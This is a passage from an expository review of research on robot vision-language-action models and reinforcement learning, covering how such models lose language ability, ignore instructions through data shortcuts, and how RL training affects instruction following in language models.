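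Merging π0.5 with PaliGemma recovered most of the lost language ability with almost no loss in robot performance. The recovered ability came from PaliGemma's parameters, so the result doesn't show that π0.5 had retained it. The team tuned and tested the robot skills on LIBERO, entirely in simulation, and didn't try changing the instructions. Regaining language didn't make the robot better at its tasks, which is unsurprising because LIBERO requires little understanding. The results show that one network can both describe a scene and act in it, but not that its understanding of the scene guides its actions.

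### Why NVIDIA could freeze its backbone

NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* (2025) describes a model for humanoid robots whose vision-language backbone stayed frozen throughout robot training. Physical Intelligence had scored 0% with the same approach. In a test with two fruits on a table, N1.5 reached for the fruit it was told to pick 93.3% of the time. Its predecessor, N1, did so 46.6% of the time, about what a robot would score if it ignored the instruction. Overall success rose from 43.3% with N1 to 83.0% with N1.5.

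At the same time, NVIDIA switched to a newer backbone, simplified the layers between the image encoder and the language model, trained the robot model to anticipate future frames, and added synthetic robot data. It credits the freezing and the simplified layers with greatly improving language following, but in its closing discussion it credits the better backbone, the anticipation of future frames and the synthetic data. In a narrower comparison, NVIDIA trained both designs from scratch on a simulated benchmark called Language Table. N1.5 scored 93.2% and N1 scored 52.8%, which suggests that the design made a large difference but doesn't isolate the effect of the freezing.

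Several differences could explain why freezing worked here. Before freezing the backbone, NVIDIA had tuned it to locate objects from descriptions and to understand physical scenes, so its vectors probably contained more of what a robot needs. N1.5 also had four trainable layers after the backbone, which could convert those vectors into a more useful form. The task, putting a fruit on a plate, was also easier than folding a shirt. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

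Other developers' choices fit the first explanation. Cai and colleagues froze their backbone while training the network that generates movements, but only after the backbone had learned to predict movements itself. NVIDIA built *GR00T N1.6* (2025) on a backbone that had already trained on tasks such as predicting the next action. It removed the four extra layers and instead let the backbone's top four layers change. NVIDIA still lists following language across many tasks as a challenge for current VLAs, so protecting the backbone had not solved the problem.

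### Learning new tasks in sequence

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (March 2026) seems to contradict all this evidence of forgetting. In the study, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, KAIST and Microsoft taught π0 and GR00T N1.5 ten LIBERO tasks, one after another, and replayed a small sample of recordings from earlier tasks while teaching each new one.

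Forgetting here is the average drop in a task's success rate after the robot moves on to later tasks, so a fall from 90% to 20% counts as 0.70. When about a fifth of the earlier data was replayed, forgetting averaged −0.016 for π0 and 0.027 for GR00T N1.5, which are both vision-language-action models (VLAs). The negative figure means that π0 improved slightly on old tasks. For small networks trained from scratch, forgetting was between 0.127 and 0.245. With only 2% of the old data, it was around 0.1 to 0.2 for the VLAs and 0.4 to 0.5 for the small networks.

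This resistance depended on replay. Without replay, forgetting on one set of tasks rose to 0.696 for π0 and 0.752 for GR00T N1.5, meaning both models lost most of what they had learned. Replay keeps some of the old robot-task data in the training mixture, much as co-training does with language data. The result is consistent with that of Cai and colleagues, whose model kept most of its language with vision-language data and lost all usable language without it.

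The two kinds of study also measured different abilities at different stages of training. The March study measured success at robot tasks in models that had already trained on a lot of robot data. By then π0 had little language ability left, scoring between 0.0 and 1.4 on all ten sets of questions in Cai and colleagues' tests. A VLA can therefore keep its robot skills very well after losing nearly all its ability to answer in words.

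The March study gives some reason to hope that lost abilities are recoverable. When the team retrained π0 on a task it had seemingly forgotten, it regained its best performance in 6% to 11% of the steps it had originally needed, while a small network needed 33% to 187%. Some of the skill must have remained in π0's parameters. If language persists in the same way, a little training on questions might restore it, but none of these studies tested this.

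### Knowledge that does not reach the arm

If a robot model can no longer write, developers can still ask it questions that it answers by moving. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) turns tests for vision-language models into short tasks in which the robot places an object to choose an answer. For example, a question about flags could become an instruction to put a block on the flag of Japan. The movement is nearly the same for every question, so a wrong choice is more likely to reflect missing knowledge than poor motor control.

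In a comparison of seven VLAs with nine vision-language models, the VLAs did well on simple concepts but fell further behind the models they came from on richer ones. VLAs with co-training tended to retain more, although with only seven VLAs, other differences could explain this. The researchers also tested how well they could predict the correct answer from the activity of each layer. Predictions were most accurate from the middle layers and less accurate from the upper ones, closer to where the model produces movements. So at least some of what the VLAs appear to have forgotten is still in the network, but their training has not taught them to act on it.

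## Why do robot models ignore instructions they can understand?

Robot models often ignore instructions because their training recordings make the words redundant. The robot instead guesses the task from the scene, which is called a vision shortcut. Researchers can discourage this by recording several tasks in the same scene. But experiments from 2026 show that a robot may then learn each instruction as a label for one familiar movement, and keep reaching for the same spot after someone has moved the object.

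### What an instruction is worth to a learner

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain the vision shortcut with a bound from information theory. Let v be what the robot's cameras see, ℓ the instruction and a the recorded movements. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits. The mutual information I(ℓ; a | v) is the amount by which reading the instruction reduces uncertainty about the movements, for someone who can already see the scene. It also equals the amount that the movements reveal about the instruction:

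I(ℓ; a | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The last step holds because uncertainty about the instruction can't be negative. So the instruction can't add more information about the movements than the uncertainty that remains about the instruction once the scene is known.

Suppose a table holds a cup and a bowl, and people asked for each equally often. The entropy is 1 bit, and a robot that ignores the words will fetch the wrong object half the time. If 99 in 100 people asked for the cup, the entropy is only

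−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits,

and a robot that always fetches the cup is right 99% of the time. If everyone asked for the cup, the entropy is zero, and reading the instruction can't improve the robot's predictions at all.

Lian and colleagues conclude that such data prevents a model from learning to depend on language. This is slightly too strong, because the bound describes the recordings and not the model. If every request in training were for the cup, a robot that reads the request and a robot that only looks for cups would make the same predictions, so they would have the same training error. A backbone that already connects the word "cup" with cups might make it easier to learn to read the request. But training wouldn't correct a robot that had learned only to look for cups, and its failure would show only when someone asked for a different object, such as a bowl.

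### Robots trained without instructions

Lian and colleagues tested how much instructions matter by training VLAs without them. On RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated household tasks, the model succeeded 44.6% of the time without instructions and 47.8% with them. They then repeated the comparison on the four parts of LIBERO. In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) later calculated how uncertain the task in each part is for someone who has seen only the starting scene, and this uncertainty accounts for most of the pattern in the results.

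| Part of LIBERO | Uncertainty about the task, given the scene | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0 bits | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 0 bits | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 0.20 bits | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 3.32 bits | 97.4% | 9.8% |

All ten tasks in LIBERO Goal start from the same scene, so a robot that picks one at random should succeed about 10% of the time. The model without instructions scored almost exactly that. In the other three parts of LIBERO, a robot can score 86% or more without instructions.

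Lian and colleagues also trained on BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two large and varied collections of real robot recordings. The error in predicted movements was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these errors comparable, but the error was more than 60% higher without instructions, so the instructions helped somewhat. When they tested the model without instructions in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the recordings, it almost never succeeded.

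### The same scene with a different request

These experiments show that a robot could often manage without instructions, but a model that does receive them might still learn to use them. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this on two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. They left a familiar scene unchanged and asked for a different object, as in the cup and bowl example.

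In simulation, the four models went for the object named in the original instruction in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the one named in the new instruction in 0.5% to 13.0%. π0.5 did best, and the two world-action models did about as badly as GR00T N1.7. On real robots, π0.5 went for the requested object in 10.8% of trials, compared with 4.2% for GR00T N1.7.

The words still had some effect. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO Object, and from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO Goal. They also used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to accurately identify the newly requested object from the models' internal activity. Information about the new request was evidently present there, even though the robots reached for something else. But the object's name is part of the input, so a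 probe could find it even if the network had never connected the name with anything in the picture.

### Training movements to reveal the instruction

Lian and colleagues' remedy, LangForce, changes the training objective and keeps the old recordings. The quantity they want to increase is

log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v) = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v).

The left side is how much more likely the movements become once the model has read the instruction. By Bayes' rule, it equals the right side, which is how much easier the instruction is to guess after seeing the movements. If a cup and a bowl are equally likely targets, reaching unmistakably for the bowl raises the probability of the right guess from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 1 bit. Reaching for a point halfway between them leaves the probability at 0.5, a gain of 0 bits.

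To estimate these probabilities, Lian and colleagues added 64 learned tokens, called action queries, to the backbone. The network that generates movements sees only the queries' vectors. Each token in the backbone can draw only on the tokens before it, so queries placed after the instruction take in both the picture and the words, while queries placed before it take in only the picture. Training uses both orders and minimises

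L = 0.7 L_words + 0.3 L_picture − 0.1 [log p(ℓ | v, q) − sg(log p(ℓ | v))].

L_words and L_picture are the errors in the movements predicted with and without the words, and q stands for the vectors of the queries that had access only to the picture. The stop-gradient sg, which knowledge insulation also uses, keeps the model from widening the difference by getting worse at predicting movements without the words. After training, the robot uses only the order that includes the words.

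The last term doesn't quite match the theory, because q is computed from the picture alone and so can't contain any information about the instruction that the picture lacks. But the term keeps training the backbone to predict words throughout robot training, which may explain part of the benefit. Lian and colleagues show an ordinary VLA answering a mathematics problem with gibberish after robot training, while the LangForce model solves it.

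LangForce raised average success in SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding the queries without the new objective raised it only to 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the objective. On RoboCasa, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. With a real arm and four kinds of vegetable, LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the ordinary model in 71. These success rates depend on both choosing the right object and handling it well. Lian and colleagues did not repeat Jiang and colleagues' test of changing the request in a familiar scene.

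### Scenes in which the robot has to read

Guo and colleagues took the opposite approach and removed the shortcut from the data. Their simulated benchmark, RoboFollow, has 75 training tasks with 50 demonstrations each. The tasks fall into six groups that share a starting scene, with 16, 16, 16, 16, 7 and 4 tasks. If K_s of the K tasks share scene s, the average uncertainty about the task is

H = Σₛ (K_s / K) log₂ K_s = (64/75) × 4 + (7/75) × 2.81 + (4/75) × 2 ≈ 3.78 bits.

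The average over the four parts of LIBERO is 0.88 bits.

Guo and colleagues trained nine robot models on these demonstrations and tested them at four levels. In one training scene, the robot learns to pick up the block to the right of a red ball. Level 0 repeats this scene and instruction. Level 1 keeps the instruction but switches the positions of the red ball and a green one, so the instruction now refers to a different block. Level 2 restores the scene and describes the block in a new combination of familiar words, such as "to the left of the red cylinder". Level 3 changes both the scene and the words. The training includes every movement the robot needs, so a failure is unlikely to be due to a missing skill.

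The evaluation also scored intent separately from execution. A robot gets credit for intent if it goes for the right object, place or route, even if it then drops what it is holding. A fifth of the score depends on the robot doing nothing unrelated after it finishes the task. These are the intent scores of the two Physical Intelligence models on instructions about spatial relations and about object properties such as colour and size.

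| Level | π0.5, spatial | π0, spatial | π0.5, properties | π0, properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: as in training | 99.1% | 98.2% | 100.0% | 95.6% |
| 1: objects swapped | 45.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 2: new wording | 58.0% | 4.1% | 32.4% | 36.3% |
| 3: both | 44.9% | 15.7% | 34.2% | 35.2% |

π0's score of zero is more revealing than a low score would be. A confused robot would sometimes choose the right block by luck. π0 never did, which suggests that it consistently went to the place where the right block had been in training.

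The models did depend on the words. Across all scenes and levels, π0.5 had an average intent score of 55.7% with instructions and 12.3% with blank ones, so the new scenes made language necessary, as Guo and colleagues intended. But the models seem to have used each sentence as a label for a task. A robot with a list of 75 sentences and a movement for each would score perfectly at level 0 without understanding any of the sentences.

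Predicting future frames made no clear difference. The two world-action models, Motus and FastWAM, averaged 36.8% and 39.3%, within the range of the seven VLAs (10.7% to 55.7%). The models also differed in size and previous training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of video, but it gives no reason to expect that switching to world-action models will solve the problem.

Other scenes tested rules about how to carry out a task. In one, the robot had to move a coloured slab without passing over another. At level 2, Guo and colleagues replaced "avoid passing over the red slab" with "pass over the green slab", which meant the same route in their set-up, and also reworded the final orientation. π0.5 completed 81.3% of these tasks with the familiar wording and none with the new wording. The test is demanding, because even a person would need to know that there were only two routes. Instructions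 with conditions, negation or an order of steps caused similar problems. When the scene changed so that the robot should follow, for example, the "otherwise" part of an instruction, π0.5's intent score fell from 84.1% to 34.0%.

### Remedies that did not close the gap

Guo and colleagues then tried several remedies on the 16 tasks about object properties, including a better backbone. PaliGemma, π0.5's backbone, correctly answered 1 of 20 questions about the scene, while Qwen3-VL-4B answered 19. But after objects swapped places, a robot model built on Qwen had an intent score of only 6.3%, compared with 75.7% for π0.5 trained on the same tasks. π0.5 may have done better because it had learned from much more robot data beforehand. Still, a backbone that could describe the scene almost perfectly was not enough to make the robot model follow instructions.

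Co-training the Qwen model on questions about images didn't help either. It scored between 0% and 3.5% with swapped objects, whichever questions Guo and colleagues used. LangForce scored 6.3% with swapped objects, the same as the ordinary Qwen model, and did worse at levels 2 and 3. Guo and colleagues also tried guidance, which exaggerates the difference the instruction makes to the predicted movements. Even mild guidance cut π0.5's score on familiar tasks from 93.6% to 55.9%.

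LangForce's objective helps explain its failure. The objective was designed for recordings in which the instruction can be inferred from the scene, which isn't possible in RoboFollow. If a robot makes a different movement for each of 16 sentences, its movements already show exactly which sentence it received, and they would do so even if the sentences were meaningless codes.

More data of the same kind helped only a little. Doubling the demonstrations from 25 to 50 per task raised π0.5's score on instructions with new wording from 33.5% to 37.8%. Training on five phrasings of each instruction instead of one raised its level 3 score from 41.5% to 53.0% but barely changed its level 2 score. In all these experiments, the objects moved by only one or two centimetres between demonstrations of a task, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested more varied layouts.

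### When the words make the scene redundant

Fixed layouts matter because the information bound also works in the other direction. If v now stands for the arrangement of the objects, then

I(v; a | ℓ) ≤ H(v | ℓ).

If the objects are always in the same places, the right side is nearly zero, and finding the named object in the picture hardly improves the robot's predictions. The robot can learn that "the block to the right of the red ball" means a particular spot on the table. In RoboFollow's training scenes, the robot has to read the instruction but gains little by looking for the object.

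*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot model that linked the word "red" to a movement instead of a colour. Robots had to choose between a red and a blue object, one above the other, and in training "red" had gone with a downward movement. When the researchers put the red object on top, GR00T N1.6 chose the requested colour in only 5% of trials, although guessing would have been right half the time. When they asked for the "top" or "bottom" object instead, it was always right.

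In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such habits in six VLAs by recording where the gripper first closed. When they asked for a different object in a familiar scene, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the usual target's place. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the requested object had stood in training, whatever was there now. Zhang and colleagues call this an instruction shortcut. It might also explain some of π0.5's errors in Jiang and colleagues' tests, which recorded the object the robot went for. The original target could have been standing in the requested object's old place.

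Zhang and colleagues then swapped the positions of the requested object and another one without changing the instruction. π0.5 reached the requested object in 42 of 200 trials, and the other five models almost never did. To test whether the models still connected the object's name to its location, the team measured how strongly the name's tokens attended to each part of the image. In PaliGemma, before any robot training, this attention followed the object to its new position. It also did in π0.5, where attention to the object was 6.4 times the average for the image. In π0 and π0-FAST, attention no longer followed the object, even before their training on LIBERO. π0 seems to have lost the connection between the name and the object, while π0.5 has kept it but usually fails to act on it.

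Attention alone doesn't show that a model uses what it attends to, so Zhang and colleagues cut connections inside π0.5. The instruction can influence the model's movements by two routes. The image tokens can attend to it and pass on the named object's location, or the tokens that produce the movements can attend to it directly. With nothing cut, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials, on a stricter count that excludes ambiguous cases. It reached the object in none when the team blocked the image tokens from attending to the instruction, and in 64 when they blocked the movement tokens instead.

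So the route through the image guided the arm towards the object, while the direct route usually pulled it back to the old place. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route cut. Both routes lead to the same spot there, so training on those scenes could not have taught the model which one to follow.

Zhang and colleagues turned this finding into a correction that needs no further training. At each step of flow matching, π0.5 predicts a direction v in which to adjust its movements. Let v_g be the part of v that disappears when the image tokens can't read the names of objects, and v_d the part that disappears when the movement tokens can't read the instruction. The corrected direction is

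ṽ = v + 5v_g − v_d,

which strengthens the first route and removes the second. On one set of tests with moved objects, this raised the share of trials in which π0.5 reached the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and its success at the whole task from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. The team chose the strengths using some of the same starting positions as the final tests, so the gains may be slightly inflated.

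The correction can amplify only a connection that still exists, so it did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name had no clear link to the right part of the image. Ordinary guidance slightly lowered the share of moved objects that π0.5 reached, from 62.6% to 61.1% across three sets of tests. Ordinary guidance amplifies both routes, including the one that leads to the object's old place, which may be another reason it failed on RoboFollow.

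### More varied data and richer prompts

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 is the best evidence that different training can produce a robot that follows instructions. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA with about five billion parameters that uses knowledge insulation to protect its backbone. Its training data included recordings from many kinds of robot in laboratories and homes, videos of people doing tasks, images and text from the web, and earlier robot models' attempts, some of which were slow or unsuccessful.

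A model that imitates both good and bad attempts will tend to perform somewhere in between. Ai and colleagues therefore describe each attempt in a longer prompt. Besides the overall task, the prompt can include the current step, the length of the attempt, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. For peeling vegetables, it might give the step "pick up the peeler", a length of 8,000 time steps, a quality of 5 and no mistake. A quarter of the training examples also include pictures of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. The researchers randomly omit parts of the prompt during training so that the model can work without them. When the robot is running, its operators always ask for a quality of 5 and no mistakes.

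These prompts should make words less redundant, because a view of a messy kitchen doesn't show which step comes next or how well the robot is about to perform it. The model therefore predicts movements better if it uses the prompt. Recordings from many homes should also weaken the shortcuts that let the model ignore instructions, because the spoons are not always in the same place.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on 14 sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. It followed considerably more of the instructions than π0.5 or its successor π0.6. It also did better on unusual requests, such as one to pick up the object "I would use to eat soup".

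In two further tests, the instructions contradicted the robot's training data. In training, robots cleared tables by putting rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin, using 12 objects. They also asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although they had only collected recordings of food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did much better than the earlier models on both tests.

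On the microwave task, however, it needed pictures of the next goal. Its world model, an image generator with 14 billion parameters, generates these from the instruction. Some of the improvement in following language therefore comes from a model that learned to connect words with images from the web and does not control the robot's arm. More generally, Ai and colleagues report success rates that are often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on new ones.

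π0.7 can also learn from spoken-style coaching. The company's announcement, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), describes asking the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. Given only that instruction, it made a few false starts and finished part of the task. It did much better when a person told it what to do step by step. The team then trained a second model to issue those steps itself, without recording any new movements. This is a much more useful kind of addressability than choosing between two objects, because a person can help a struggling robot by explaining what to do next.

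The results don't show which part of the recipe made π0.7 follow instructions better. When Ai and colleagues retrained it without the most varied fifth of its robot data, it did much worse at new tasks such as scooping rice. Removing a random fifth did little harm. This is good evidence that variety helps with new tasks, but the experiment didn't measure whether the robot changed its behaviour when the request changed. It is also hard to know how new the tasks were. After a long search, the company found two recordings of its robots closing an air fryer. Guo and colleagues did not include π0.7 among their nine models.

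### Is the fault in action training or in the data?

The evidence points mainly to the training data. In Lian and colleagues' experiments, a standard vision-language-action model trained by standard imitation had a 97.4% success rate on LIBERO Goal, where it had to read the instruction to know which of ten tasks to do. Learning to move therefore doesn't stop a model from using words. But imitation teaches a model to use words only as much as the recordings require, and often it only needs to treat the instruction as a label for the task.

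To make a robot use both the request and the scene, the recordings would have to vary both. Suppose a cup is on the left and a bowl on the right in half the recordings, with the positions swapped in the rest, and people ask for each object equally often in both layouts. A robot that uses only the scene, or that has learned a fixed place for each word, will reach the wrong way half the time. The request and the layout each give no information about the correct direction alone, but either one adds a full bit once the robot has the other, so the robot has to find the named object. With only two objects and two layouts, it could still memorise all four cases. With hundreds of each, learning to look for the object would probably be easier than memorising.

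Action training is still partly responsible. π0 and π0-FAST had lost the link between names and moved objects before they were trained on LIBERO, so they started that training less able to follow instructions than π0.5 was. Varied layouts might also do little to help models follow new combinations of familiar words, which would require more varied descriptions. An experiment could settle the matter by training the same model on equal numbers of recordings with either few or many layouts and descriptions, then testing each version on new ones. None of these studies has done this.

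Exceptions would still be difficult even with varied layouts, because they are rare. If people tell a robot to leave the plates alone in one kitchen out of a hundred and to clear them in the rest, the instruction provides only 0.08 bits of information on average about what to do. Developers who want robots to respect such requests may have to record them far more often than people make them.

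## Does reinforcement learning weaken instruction following?

RL usually damages a model's existing abilities less than training it to imitate examples does. But RL reliably improves instruction following only when the reward depends on following instructions. Language models trained on mathematics with RL solved more problems, but they mostly followed other instructions in the same prompt about as well as before or less well.

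### How RL changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate answers that people or other models wrote, while RL trains it on its own scored answers. If π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, the two methods minimise these averages:

SFT: −E[log π(y | x)], where y comes from the examples

RL: −E[A(x, y) log π(y | x)], where y comes from the model

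Here A is the advantage, which measures how much better an answer scored than the model's other answers to the same prompt. GRPO, a common RL method, computes it by subtracting the average score for that group of answers from the answer's score, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, those two get an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six get about −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. RL therefore mostly shifts probability among answers the model already gives.

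Developers who add a KL penalty maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r is the reward, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose we give a model a maths problem and ask it to answer entirely in lower case. The table shows how often it might give each kind of answer before training and after three kinds of training, each taken to its limit with no penalty.

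| Answer | Before | RL for correct answers | RL for correct answers in lower case | Imitating correct answers with capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, lower case | 10% | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Correct, with capitals | 30% | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Wrong, lower case | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong, with capitals | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KL divergence from the start | 0 | 0.92 | 2.30 | 1.20 |

When the reward depends only on correctness, RL removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of obedient to disobedient correct answers at 1 to 3. Obedience falls from 30% to 25% because correct answers were already slightly more likely than wrong ones to contain capitals. If correctness and the use of capitals had been unrelated, obedience would have stayed at 30%. With a penalty of β = 0.5, correct answers would rise from 40% to 83% instead of 100%, and the ratio would still be 1 to 3.

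In real training, one set of parameters produces the answers to every prompt, so a change that helps with one problem also alters the model's answers to others.

### Why RL forgets less than imitation

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that RL tends to find solutions close to the starting model. They prove that keeping only a model's correct answers, as in the table's second column of percentages, gives the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original. Under idealised assumptions that real networks don't fully meet, RL converges to the closest solution the network can represent. SFT fits the examples it is given, which may take the model further from where it started.

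They tested this on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, which they trained separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. For each task they trained dozens of models with SFT and RL under different settings, so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. The RL training used a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six unrelated tests, including IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

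The RL models' performance on the old tests hardly changed as the models learned the new tasks, while the SFT models' performance fell a lot, especially after training on mathematics. But the comparison combines six tests, so a fall in instruction following could have gone unnoticed.

A model's KL divergence from its starting version, measured on the new task, predicted how much it forgot, regardless of the training method. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. In that experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would keep this divergence smallest, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. In another comparison, RL that used only the model's correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, which also learns from incorrect ones. RL's advantage therefore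 seems to come from training on the model's own answers.

Later work supports the finding that RL causes less forgetting than SFT more clearly than it supports KL divergence as the explanation. *GFT* (2026) found that training a small mathematics model with GRPO kept it closer to the original than SFT did and preserved more of its abilities. But in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the RL model retained more than the SFT model even though its KL divergence was larger. The SFT model had reorganised more of the internal circuits that performed the old task.

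How much a model forgets also depends on the training examples. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models on solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The model from the Qwen family forgot much less than the one from Google's Gemma family, probably because the solutions resembled what it would have written itself. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) found that, in a simple theoretical model, SFT on new data alone drives old behaviour to zero, while mixing in old data keeps old behaviour at the same share as the old data. Co-training helps robot models keep their language for the same reason.

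### Does RL create new behaviour?

If RL only makes existing behaviour more frequent, it can't teach a model to follow an instruction that the model never follows. Researchers test for new behaviour with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 16%, but with 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If RL raises the first probability to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

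In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. RL models did better with one attempt, but their starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts. The team also read the starting model's answers to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one answer had sound reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain the pattern.

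The main evidence on the other side is *ProRL* (2025). Mingjie Liu and colleagues ran RL for much longer than usual and reported that it expanded the set of problems a model could solve. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) tested 20 released RL models, including a later version of the ProRL model. Under short token limits, much of their apparent improvement came from finishing an answer before running out of tokens. Problems that the starting model failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score. Of 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, just 3.5% remained in that category when Yang drew more answers or read the solutions.

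However, *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a clearer expansion in a model that writes formal specifications for programs. With up to 256 attempts per problem, 33 of about 300 problems were solved only by the RL model and one only by its starting model. The gap was still shrinking as the number of attempts grew, so the starting model might have solved some of those 33 with more attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports mixed results. With 64 attempts at each, a starting model could already solve all 29 problems that RL had apparently fixed. But after progress seemed to have stopped, another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

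Sharpening existing skills and creating new abilities may be partly the same thing. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates new abilities by making the simpler skills they depend on more reliable. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds in about 35% of attempts. The model can then solve a problem it almost never solved before, without learning any new steps.

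Reinforcement learning has plenty of room to make models more reliable at following instructions they can already follow. *VerIF* (2025) tested two models on IFEval and found that their scores rose by more than 20% when they had 64 attempts instead of one, so they could already follow many of the instructions they usually broke.

### Obedience after training on mathematics

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a test of 420 mathematics problems with extra instructions, such as answering in Chinese, avoiding commas or ending with an exact phrase. The best of the 23 reasoning models tested, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction in only 50.71% of prompts.

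To see whether training was responsible, Fu and colleagues trained four models on mathematics in several ways. These are the results for two of them.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: followed all instructions | Qwen2.5-7B: mathematics score | Qwen2.5-1.5B: followed all instructions | Qwen2.5-1.5B: mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95% | 13.59% | 10.00% | 1.21% |
| SFT | 7.86% | 23.10% | 7.86% | 4.20% |
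| SFT, then RL | 7.62% | 32.82% | 7.86% | 12.54% |
| RL only | 10.48% | 28.39% | 9.52% | 14.58% |
| RL with a small reward for format | 14.52% | 24.80% | 10.95% | 11.17% |

The evidence is too weak to fully support their conclusion that training for reasoning makes models less obedient. With 420 prompts, differences of one or two percentage points could easily be chance, and only the larger model's drops are clear. SFT also did more harm than RL alone in three of the four models, as we would expect from *RL's Razor*.

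Long reasoning seems to be part of the problem. Models followed fewer instructions when they reasoned for longer before answering, and fewer still when researchers forced them to continue. Repeating the instructions at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score from 43.81% to 59.29%, although its share of correct answers fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. The model could evidently follow many of the instructions it had broken, so the ability seems more unused than overwritten. Models do even worse when the instruction applies to the reasoning itself. In *ReasonIF* (2025), every open model tested complied in fewer than 25% of its reasoning texts.

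The best test of what the reward contributes comes from *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), in which Wei, Su and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, one with a reward for correct mathematics and the other with a reward for following checkable instructions. They then tested both models on problems that required correct mathematics and instruction following together.

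| Test and training | Correct | Followed instructions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathIF, before RL | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% |
| MathIF, RL on mathematics | 47.2% | 25.3% | 11.8% |
| MathIF, RL on instructions | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% |
| ReasonIF, before RL | 46.7% | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| ReasonIF, RL on mathematics | 52.2% | 23.5% | 12.6% |
| ReasonIF, RL on instructions | 43.8% | 39.1% | 17.1% |

RL on mathematics barely changed how often the model followed instructions. The simple account, in which RL only reweights the answers a model already gives, predicts this quite well. Before training, 26% of correct answers on MathIF also followed the instructions (9.4 of every 35.9), close to the 25.0% for all answers, so favouring correct answers should have little effect on instruction following. The same calculation predicts 23.3% on ReasonIF, where the trained model scored 23.5%. The close match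 may be partly luck, because these are averages over many problems and the team ran each kind of training only once.

On ordinary prompts, RL on mathematics raised the model's average IFEval score by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts on which it succeeded at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. The model had become more consistent, always following some instructions and never following others. A later round of RL would have trouble teaching it to follow the second group, because it would rarely produce a success to reward.

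### Rewarding models for following instructions

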